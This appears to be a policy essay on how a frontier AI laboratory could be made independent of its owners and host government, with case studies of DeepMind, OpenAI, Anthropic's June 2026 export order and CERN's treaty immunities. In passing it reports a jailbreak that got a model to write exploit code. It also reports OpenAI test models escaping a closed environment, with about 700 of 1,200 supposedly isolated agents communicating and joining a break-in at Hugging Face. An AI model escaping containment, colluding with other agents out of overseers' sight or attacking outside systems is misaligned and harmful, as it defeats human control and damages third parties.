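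An aircraft maker can sell a successful design for decades, whereas an AI model may be out of date within months. Member governments would therefore have to keep paying for new models, and they could argue again over who gets the jobs at each round of funding. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and pilot schemes without producing a competitor to the American cloud companies. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aeroplanes and customers with binding orders.

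No government has yet founded an Airbus for AI. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, brought about 30 researchers and partners to Paris in May 2026, where they produced an initial technical design for a jointly built frontier model, according to the group's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026). The closest funded project is the laboratory that seven European countries launched in December, though it is far smaller than a frontier developer.

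### The price of reaching the frontier

Leicht estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for around three million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to hold them. He allows $65 billion for staff, including payments to researchers who would give up shares in American laboratories, and $80 billion for measures to keep voters' support, such as cheaper electricity. The rest would cover energy, rented compute, access to foreign coding agents and the purchase of existing AI companies. He admits that he is not an expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers could be far off.

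The total comes to $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five American companies expect to invest in 2026. Rich countries could afford this together, but membership is a bigger problem. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia might join, but doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would risk their ties with Washington. The project would then lack South Korea's memory chips and Britain's testing expertise. Members might also leave if the United States offered them data centres and exemptions from export controls. Leicht would make each country irrevocably commit most of its money in advance.

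He does not expect any of this to happen, and prefers deals for access to American models while such deals are still possible. But he rejects the cheaper option of staying a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if the United States withholds its best models, followers will have nothing to copy and their own models will be too weak, and that if it keeps selling them, other countries can buy them instead.

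This argument overlooks intermediate cases. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models was temporary, and a slightly weaker model would have kept a hospital or ministry running until access returned. A fallback also helps buyers refuse bad terms. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* makes a similar case for a shared open model, one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive.

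### Whether national efforts help the strongest

The main objection to Hogarth's argument is that national AI policies may help the countries that are already ahead. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) asks how governments nurture AI, whether their methods distort trade, and whether some countries gain at others' expense. Aaronson studied the first question using process tracing, which follows causes and effects within individual cases. She then examined policies on data and computing infrastructure, as well as American efforts to deny China chips, data and capital, and used economic research to judge the likely consequences.

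Many of the policies Aaronson examined had ordinary domestic aims. European privacy law lets personal data flow freely only to places whose protections the EU has approved, 15 of them in 2024. The EU also reserves its publicly funded AI factories for European users, while Chinese cities have promised start-ups vouchers for computing time. She thinks such measures can distort trade even when nobody intends it. She contrasts the EU's data-sharing schemes, designed mainly for European organisations, with Japan's, which welcome foreign companies. She is most critical of the United States, which has gone further than any other country in denying a rival the means to build AI.

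Aaronson concludes that nationalist policies appear to help countries with the largest and most established technology companies, and are a poor way to build trust. Few governments can match the biggest spenders, and even Germany has struggled to keep up. Developing countries may end up paying rents to the countries that subsidise their own AI industries.

Her evidence supports a warning better than a general rule. She describes her cases as "selective, descriptive and incomplete" and notes that the governments adopting these policies tend to be rich and already strong in AI, so it is hard to tell how much the policies helped companies that might have prospered anyway. She also finds no clear answer on whether such policies help or harm innovation. Her point about trust is plausible, but she does not measure trust before and after a policy.

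The study also shows how middle powers can end up strengthening another country's nationalism. In 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of advanced chip-making machines to limit China's ability to make AI chips, a goal it shared with the United States. Britain, Canada and Japan also introduced controls.

### One pooled effort or many champions

Defenders of a coalition can reply that Aaronson's objection applies mainly to countries acting alone. Ten national champions would duplicate one another's work and compete for the same researchers. A pooled effort would avoid much of this waste and be harder for a foreign company to buy. Tan and colleagues give the example of Silo, a Finnish AI company that used publicly funded supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. Aaronson thinks more competition will lead to better AI, so a new supplier that traded openly would fit her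 argument.

Pooling still risks adding a third bloc to the race. In Armstrong's model, a third determined competitor makes disaster more likely, and Leicht's project would be one, since it aims to deploy a frontier model within about two years. Brookings' coalition would add much less pressure, because better software for railways and hospitals would not overtake anyone's most advanced model. A shared open model behind the frontier falls somewhere in between. It might push the leading companies to move faster to protect their sales, but it would not give either superpower a new rival for first place.

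The coalition's rules on access would determine whether outsiders benefit. Brookings proposes giving countries and companies rights to shared infrastructure and intellectual property in return for their contributions. This discourages members from taking the benefits without contributing, but it creates a club rather than a public good. Leicht would let other countries pay for a lower level of access without full voting rights. Under either proposal, Kenya would get little unless it had money or something else the members wanted.

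Tapscott's proposal is closer to what Hogarth wanted, because members would jointly support open models, research tools and public data that developing countries could use too. A coalition could combine these approaches by reserving computing time and votes for contributors while releasing its models to everyone, except any that would be dangerous to share. Its members would still get first use of new models and a say in what to build next. They would give up some income from sales, but a coalition that trails the frontier would probably not earn much that way anyway.

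## Independence from owners: the cases of DeepMind and OpenAI

Middle powers would have to build a frontier laboratory almost from scratch. In 2018 Hogarth looked instead to two existing laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, to lead an international effort. Both claimed to work for humanity rather than for a country, but depended on rich backers. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. OpenAI was still a non-profit, but it would soon need far more money than its donors were giving. Their later histories are a test of whether a company laboratory can pursue an international agenda when its funders want something else.

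### DeepMind's plan to leave Google

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their aims when they sold the company to Google. They reportedly obtained an independent ethics board to oversee their technology and a promise that Google would not put it to military use. The board met once, in 2015, and then lapsed. That year the founders began negotiating for stronger protections.

They proposed to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" limited by guarantee. Companies with this British legal form, common among charities, have no shareholders who could sell them, only members who promise to pay a small sum if the company fails. The board's nine seats would have been split equally among DeepMind, Google's parent company Alphabet, and independent members. If decisions needed a simple majority, DeepMind and Alphabet would each have needed the votes of two independent members to win a dispute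 with the other. But the two companies would have had six votes between them, so the independent members could not have stopped anything on which the two agreed.

Despite its name, the global interest company would have had no seats for governments or international bodies. The three independents would have had to represent the rest of the world, so it would have mattered a great deal who chose them.

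DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman also planned to raise $5 billion in outside funding. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, citing Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, reports that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the founders leave.

DeepMind's costs in 2019 were a little over £700 million, so $5 billion would have paid for about five years of work on that scale. According to Axios, OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and at that rate $5 billion would last about four months.

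Google had strong commercial reasons to refuse. It had covered DeepMind's losses for years, and in 2019 Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had been calling AI the future of the company since 2016, so Google was unlikely to hand its best researchers to a body where it had three votes out of nine. The founders could threaten to resign, but Google owned the code and the computers, so they would have had to start again. They had much more bargaining power in early 2014, before they agreed to sell DeepMind to Google.

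Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

### Promises that Google could change

After the talks failed, Hassabis focused on building trust with Google's leaders instead of binding them legally, which left Google in control of the rules. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google had pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

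*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes how DeepMind's staff fought the contract. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, had spent months lobbying for limits and proposed a body to review such uses. Hassabis referred him to two policy staff. Turner resigned in June, after Google signed the contract. In May, a group in London had started the first attempt to unionise a frontier AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

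Other countries can hardly treat DeepMind as neutral while its models serve one country's military. This is a problem for an international laboratory, even if one believes that a democracy's armed forces should have the best AI. DeepMind's founders foresaw the problem in 2014, but their safeguards failed because the owner could revise them.

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman, telling staff he wanted time for the big picture. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, which he runs from Google's headquarters in California. He reports directly to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. Three engineers told Nolan that the change moved power away from London and cost the laboratory some of its independence. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps separate leadership and research autonomy. Both accounts could be true, since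 a laboratory can choose what to study while its parent company decides who uses the results.

### An American watchdog as a first step

A few weeks earlier, Hassabis had proposed outside supervision for the whole industry, calling on the United States in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to set up a standards body for frontier models. He thinks AGI, which he defines as AI with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, is probably only a few years away, and that a commercial and geopolitical race is outpacing people's understanding of it.

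His template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers under government oversight. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, models from any country would have to pass them before release in the American market. The proposed body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

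Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that independent members would hold most of the seats on the watchdog's board and that the watchdog would answer to the US government. Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration, rival laboratories and European officials, and wanted it running before the end of 2026. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised the idea.

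Hassabis hopes that if the United States starts testing models, other countries will agree on shared standards. The size of the American market makes this somewhat plausible, because a Chinese or French developer would have to submit its models or lose American customers. But foreign governments would have no say in the tests, and Hassabis does not explain how Washington would come to share control of them. The industry would also provide most of the funding, which would give the companies being tested some influence over the tester.

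The timing of the tests is another weakness. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least one of them was unreleased, so a check 30 days before its release would have come too late.

### The case for staying with a rich parent

Google's money gave DeepMind's scientists a freedom that few competitors had. According to Axios, it let them do speculative research without worrying as much about revenue, and Hassabis has said he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". DeepMind developed AlphaFold under this arrangement. With a European research institute, it put more than 200 million predicted protein structures online, free for anyone to use. If DeepMind had been operating on $5 billion, it might have had to sell them. The database is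 a global public good, and no intergovernmental AI body has yet produced anything comparable.

Officials and rival chief executives listened to Hassabis's plan for a watchdog partly because he ran one of the few laboratories it would supervise.

The argument is strong for research and publication but much weaker for control over how a parent company uses its laboratory's work, as the Pentagon contract showed. Google could share protein structures freely because it was not selling them, but DeepMind's openness had limits. When it announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, DeepMind at first withheld the code and later released it for non-commercial use only, while Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, worked on commercial uses.

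A laboratory also has options other than belonging to a rich parent company or being short of money. Anthropic raised money from many investors, including Google, without becoming a subsidiary of any of them, and it refused the military terms that Google accepted. The refusal brought it into conflict with its own government, which is a separate problem from control by owners. But if DeepMind had become independent with too little money, it would probably have faced the pressures that changed OpenAI.

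### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI started in 2015 with the independence that DeepMind was asking for. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations. In April 2018, two months before Hogarth's essay, OpenAI published a Charter in which it declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and acknowledged that its mission would need substantial resources.

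The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its most unusual promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

In Armstrong's race model, this kind of promise reduces danger because one team leaves the race and joins another. The promise also has no nationality requirement, so a joint laboratory founded by governments could qualify.

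The main weakness of OpenAI's promise is that the company would judge for itself whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to AGI. It left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise does not apply while OpenAI believes it is ahead, and it gives no guidance if two careful rivals are equally close. The trigger may no longer be remote. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal and AI policy groups critical of the company, Altman said in a recent interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, some of OpenAI's rivals are probably within two years of it as well.

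OpenAI's current position is unclear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves out the promise. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Such collaboration could slow development, but it does not commit OpenAI to leave the race. However, the Charter is still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact, and the company's agreements with two state governments require it to keep the Charter as its principles. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the company will no longer step aside. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm the promise and explain how it would carry it out.

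Other commitments have proved easier to change. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said that the promise and a cap on investors' returns would help keep its incentives sound. It has since removed the cap. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that in 2024 the organisation cut its mission statement to a single sentence that did not mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, counts this among six revisions. A body that can rewrite its purpose so often gives outsiders little to hold it to, although the words of a mission statement matter less than what a company does.

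### The countries plan

While OpenAI was drafting its Charter, its leaders discussed how to deal with governments. In 2017, Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser, presented ways to avoid an AI arms race. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories tied to an international body, which Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* describes as a body for cooperation on AI safety.

Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly suggested nearly the opposite. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* summarises a New Yorker investigation in which former employees described a "countries plan" to enrich OpenAI by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps starting with a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, called it "a prisoner’s dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", and said it implicitly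 made it dangerous for a country not to pay.

OpenAI rejects this account as "ridiculous". It says nobody took such a plan seriously and people at most discussed, in general terms, how to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker, which reviewed documents from the time, reported that the plan was popular with executives, who abandoned it only after employees talked of quitting. OpenAI never billed any government, so the episode is better evidence of what some leaders were willing to consider than of what OpenAI would have done.

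Both ideas would have given OpenAI ties to many countries. Under the countries plan, each government would have paid out of fear that a rival would get ahead, the same fear that drives AI nationalism. OpenAI would have kept control of the decisions, though having a dozen governments as paying customers might have made it look more international than a laboratory with a single rich owner. Hedley's coalition would have required the laboratories to share some decisions with an outside body, which is harder to sell to investors.

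OpenAI works with many governments, but it is closest to the US government. In 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, which helps foreign governments build data centres and adapt its products, in coordination with the US government. On 28 February 2026 it signed a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access. Axios reports that it also limited GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the US government had vetted. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) lists resisting concentrated power as its first principle. A Kenyan ministry could benefit from OpenAI's products and from OpenAI's signature on the Paris Call, but it would be a customer with no say in the company's decisions.

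### When the board dismissed Altman

OpenAI created a commercial arm in 2019 to raise the money that donors had not given. The non-profit's board kept legal control of it, and no investor could outvote the board.

In November 2023 the directors used that control to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, supplied its computers and held rights to use its technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

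The board may have misjudged Altman, and it explained its decision badly. But its legal power would have been just as fragile if it had acted for a better reason. Many employees held a financial stake in the company and would have lost money if the board had put humanity's interests ahead of the company's value.

Employees sometimes oppose a laboratory's owners. The threat of resignations reportedly ended the countries plan in 2017, when OpenAI was small and each researcher was hard to replace. At Google, 580 signatures from a workforce of well over 150,000 did not stop a contract. Staff can protect a laboratory's mission when most of them share it and can find work elsewhere, but they can also leave with a chief executive dismissed by the people responsible for protecting that mission.

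### What OpenAI's non-profit kept

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, making a stock market listing possible. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept several important powers.

- It alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them, through a special class of shares called Class N.
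- The corporation needs its written approval to change the mission, sell or merge major assets, or issue new shares that could elect directors.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions and halt the release of a model.

The corporation's directors must also consider only the mission, not investors' profits, when they decide on safety and security. Google never gave DeepMind's founders rights like these. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in court in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance.

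The Foundation's directors hold these powers, but nine of the 11 also sit on the corporation's board, which they are supposed to control. Not For Private Gain complained that Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a later review by critics, records that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second in September, which met the agreement's minimum of two about six weeks before the deadline.

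The committee also seems to lack staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. Without such help, they may not learn of a danger in time to use their right to halt a release. In the break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's own responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The company has put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation, but nobody outside knows whether it heard about the earlier warnings.

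The Foundation's wealth creates a less obvious conflict of interest. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it gave about $41 million in grants that year. It has since announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over a year. Gradually selling even a quarter of its stake would cover the €31.5 billion laboratory that Juijn and colleagues proposed for Europe. But the stake would lose much of its value if OpenAI kept its promise to stop competing. The Foundation, which guards that promise, therefore has a large financial reason not to invoke it, even if none of its directors would gain personally.

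Outside enforcement rests mainly with officials in two American states. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) welcomed concessions to protect safety and charitable assets, and OpenAI's commitment to stay in California. Under one of the terms, the Foundation holds its charitable assets for the benefit of Californians. State supervision won concessions that OpenAI might not have offered by itself. But California's attorney general answers to California voters, and a person in Nairobi or Jakarta who thinks OpenAI has neglected humanity has no comparable official to appeal to.

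### Control of ideas, staff, money and rules

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes similar promises to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The practical arrangements behind these promises differ much more than the promises themselves.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the intellectual property? | Google | The corporation, though Microsoft has rights to use much of it |
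| Who employs the staff? | Google | The corporation, for nearly all of them |
| Who pays for compute? | Google, out of its profits | Investors, lenders and customers |
| Who can change the charter? | Google | The corporation, if the Foundation approves and gives the attorneys general notice |

OpenAI compares well with DeepMind on its charter, but on the other three points its non-profit depends on a company that must keep investors interested. Funding is the hardest problem because a laboratory that runs short of money will offer its backers whatever else they want. OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to its technology in return for capital and computers, and later gave up its cap on profits to attract more investment. DeepMind did not have to make such gradual concessions because it had sold the whole company at the start.

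A laboratory that wanted to serve many countries would therefore need to settle who owns its work and who supplies its compute before its first large investment. It could place its models and patents in a separate foundation and license them to its funders, so that a funder who left could not take them away. It could also ask for multi-year compute contracts, much as CERN's members commit their money in advance. These measures would not make it rich enough to match Google, but they would give it time to find another backer if one turned hostile.

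Class N shares could be a model for giving other countries a say in a laboratory's charter. A laboratory could issue a similar share to a foundation with trustees from many countries, giving the foundation the right to block a change of mission and to appoint some directors. The trustees would need their own staff and money from outside the laboratory, or they would become as dependent as OpenAI's committee. Investors would accept such a share most readily in a young company, as they accepted OpenAI's unusual structure in 2019. Once a laboratory is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, its owners see a veto for outsiders as a loss and have strong reason to refuse it, as Google did.

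## Independence from the host government

A foundation with a veto can stop a laboratory's owners from changing its mission, but it has no power over the laboratory's host government. In June 2026 a single letter from the US government led Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most capable models from customers worldwide.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). *US blocks foreign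 access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the restriction as the first export control to target specific AI models.

The order left Americans free to use the models but covered foreigners, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

The order did not exempt US allies. Ten days earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced that about 150 more organisations would get an earlier version of Mythos. The new partners included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited by Capital Brief. Rieger's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere,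 calling the order a "massive wake-up call".

### How dangerous the flaw was

Lutnick gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein (2026) quotes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. He thought the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon. He said officials acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

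Anthropic described a much smaller problem, in which Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

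If Anthropic's results are right, the order removed little danger, because foreigners could get the same help from a Chinese model that the US government cannot switch off. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and officials could reasonably worry that someone would extend the technique to something worse. That worry would justify a short pause while experts checked, but it is a much weaker reason for a ban by nationality, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

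### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for Lutnick's order novel and uncertain. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet his order covered all foreign nationals. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users send questions and get answers without ever seeing the weights. The department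 had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could reply that foreign laboratories can use distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that giving a foreigner in the United States the version of an ordinary program that computers run does not count as an export under the same rule, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's case more plausible, at least for weights and for answers that would help an attacker. He adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Lawmakers evidently doubted that the existing rules covered it.

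An order that covered only the weights would not have affected ordinary customers, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, but it would have stopped many of the company's foreign researchers from working on them. At an international laboratory in the United States, a similar order could stop most of the staff from doing such work.

A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. An export control can therefore achieve its purpose before a judge decides whether it is lawful.

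### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Everyone else still needed a licence. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to its other partners, including foreign ones. In August it opened the model's defensive abilities to more users through cybersecurity companies (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026).

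Anthropic made concessions to get the licence requirement lifted. It added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised the US government early access to its most capable new models, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and staff and computing time for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to reinstate the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

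Sometimes a government request was enough. On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request (South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026)). OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best products for more than two weeks, which probably made it take the request seriously.

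The order may also encourage the nationalism that a counterweight should reduce. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that allies can now see how quickly they could lose access to a frontier model. It predicts a stronger push for national models and more reliance on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had clashed with the US government earlier in 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but objected to a supplier setting the terms. President Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy, and told federal agencies to stop working with it. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic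 a supply-chain risk under a procurement law, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

The designation barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, though MeriTalk notes that they could still use it elsewhere. In court in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might set new limits later (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). This is a fair concern for a military that might depend on a model during an operation. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the Pentagon could have stopped buying from the company instead, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder steps first.

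Anthropic brought two lawsuits. In March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's wider ban on Claude, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but thought its interests "seem primarily financial in nature", as longform.social quotes them. They weighed this against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's access to AI during a war.

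In August Lin ruled the designation unlawful. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle the government to punish its critics, and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said afterwards that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

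The Pentagon had good reason to want a dependable supplier, but its continued interest in Anthropic, which Lin points out, makes its stated fear of sabotage hard to believe. The dispute is less alarming for an international laboratory than the June order, because Anthropic lost military business but kept its foreign customers. A body that sold nothing to the Pentagon would have lost even less.

### What a host state can do

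A host state can pressure a laboratory in several ways, including export control and procurement. The limits listed here come mainly from American law.

| Lever | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Officials require a licence before a laboratory shares technology with foreigners | It may not cover the use of a model that stays on its owner's servers |
| Emergency powers | The president declares an emergency and blocks dealings with foreigners, or makes companies fill government orders first | Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers |
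| Procurement | Agencies stop buying from a laboratory and make their contractors stop too | It mainly hurts laboratories that sell to the state or its suppliers |
| Investment review | Officials block or undo foreign shareholdings | It hardly affects a laboratory with no foreign investors |
| Visas | Officials refuse foreign researchers entry or permission to work | Researchers can work from abroad if export rules allow it |
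| Data-centre permits | Authorities refuse building permission or a connection to the grid | It works slowly, and poorly against a site that is already running |

Export control is the most dangerous of these for a counterweight because it applies specifically to foreigners. It could prevent a laboratory that existed to share AI with many countries from doing so, even if the laboratory kept its money, staff and buildings.

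A government can also exploit a laboratory's other needs. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. A public laboratory would have no share sale to protect, but its host government might be its largest funder.

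### China's power over its laboratories

Chinese AI companies are subject to similar government powers and have weaker protection from the courts. Beijing used investment review to undo the sale of Manus. Since 2020 its list of restricted technology exports has included recommendation algorithms like TikTok's, which gave officials a say in any sale of the app. Developers must also pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the Chinese public.

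The Chinese government can exert pressure on people as well as products. Its 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. An international laboratory that hired such people could lose them even if the government gave the laboratory no orders.

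A Chinese company is very unlikely to win a ruling like Lin's, because the Communist Party supervises the courts. But Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models, and Beijing cannot take back a model that people abroad have already downloaded, though it can forbid the next release. A user in Nairobi can therefore rely more safely on a Chinese model they have already downloaded than on a current American one, even though the Chinese model's developer has less freedom.

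### The protection a treaty gives

Governments can agree in advance not to use their ordinary powers against a laboratory. CERN's founding convention of 1953 gives it legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. CERN also has headquarters agreements with its two hosts, signed by Switzerland in 1955 and France in 1965. A 2004 protocol details the usual protections.

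- Officials may enter CERN's premises only with the director-general's permission, which they may assume they have in a fire or similar disaster.
- CERN's archives and documents are inviolable, so officials may not search or seize them.
- Courts cannot hear most claims against CERN or order the seizure of its property. Exceptions include road accidents, the enforcement of arbitration awards, and cases where CERN waives its immunity.
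- Staff are immune from prosecution for what they do or write as part of their work, and keep this protection after they leave.

If Anthropic had been an international organisation like CERN, Lutnick could not ordinarily have sent inspectors into its data centres or fined it for refusing to obey. A new treaty would have to mention model weights explicitly, because CERN's rules were written with documents in mind.

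Even CERN's protocol on immunities lets each state take precautions in the interests of its security, although the government should first consult CERN if it can. This exception has caused little trouble because particle physics rarely threatens a state's security. With frontier AI, a host could use it to override the immunities, since Lutnick's whole case rested on national security. The founders of an AI laboratory would need a much narrower exception, with a time limit and someone other than the host to judge whether the host had used it properly.

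### What immunity leaves exposed

A headquarters agreement binds the host government, but much of what a laboratory needs comes from other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. It exempted 18 allies, but not Switzerland. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Had it taken effect, having inviolable premises would not have helped an AI laboratory or other organisation near CERN in Geneva to obtain chips.

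A host government could also halt an AI laboratory without entering the building if it could get the power company to cut the electricity. CERN, for example, takes most of its power from the French grid. In 2022, when Europe was short of energy, CERN voluntarily shut down its accelerators for the winter two weeks early.

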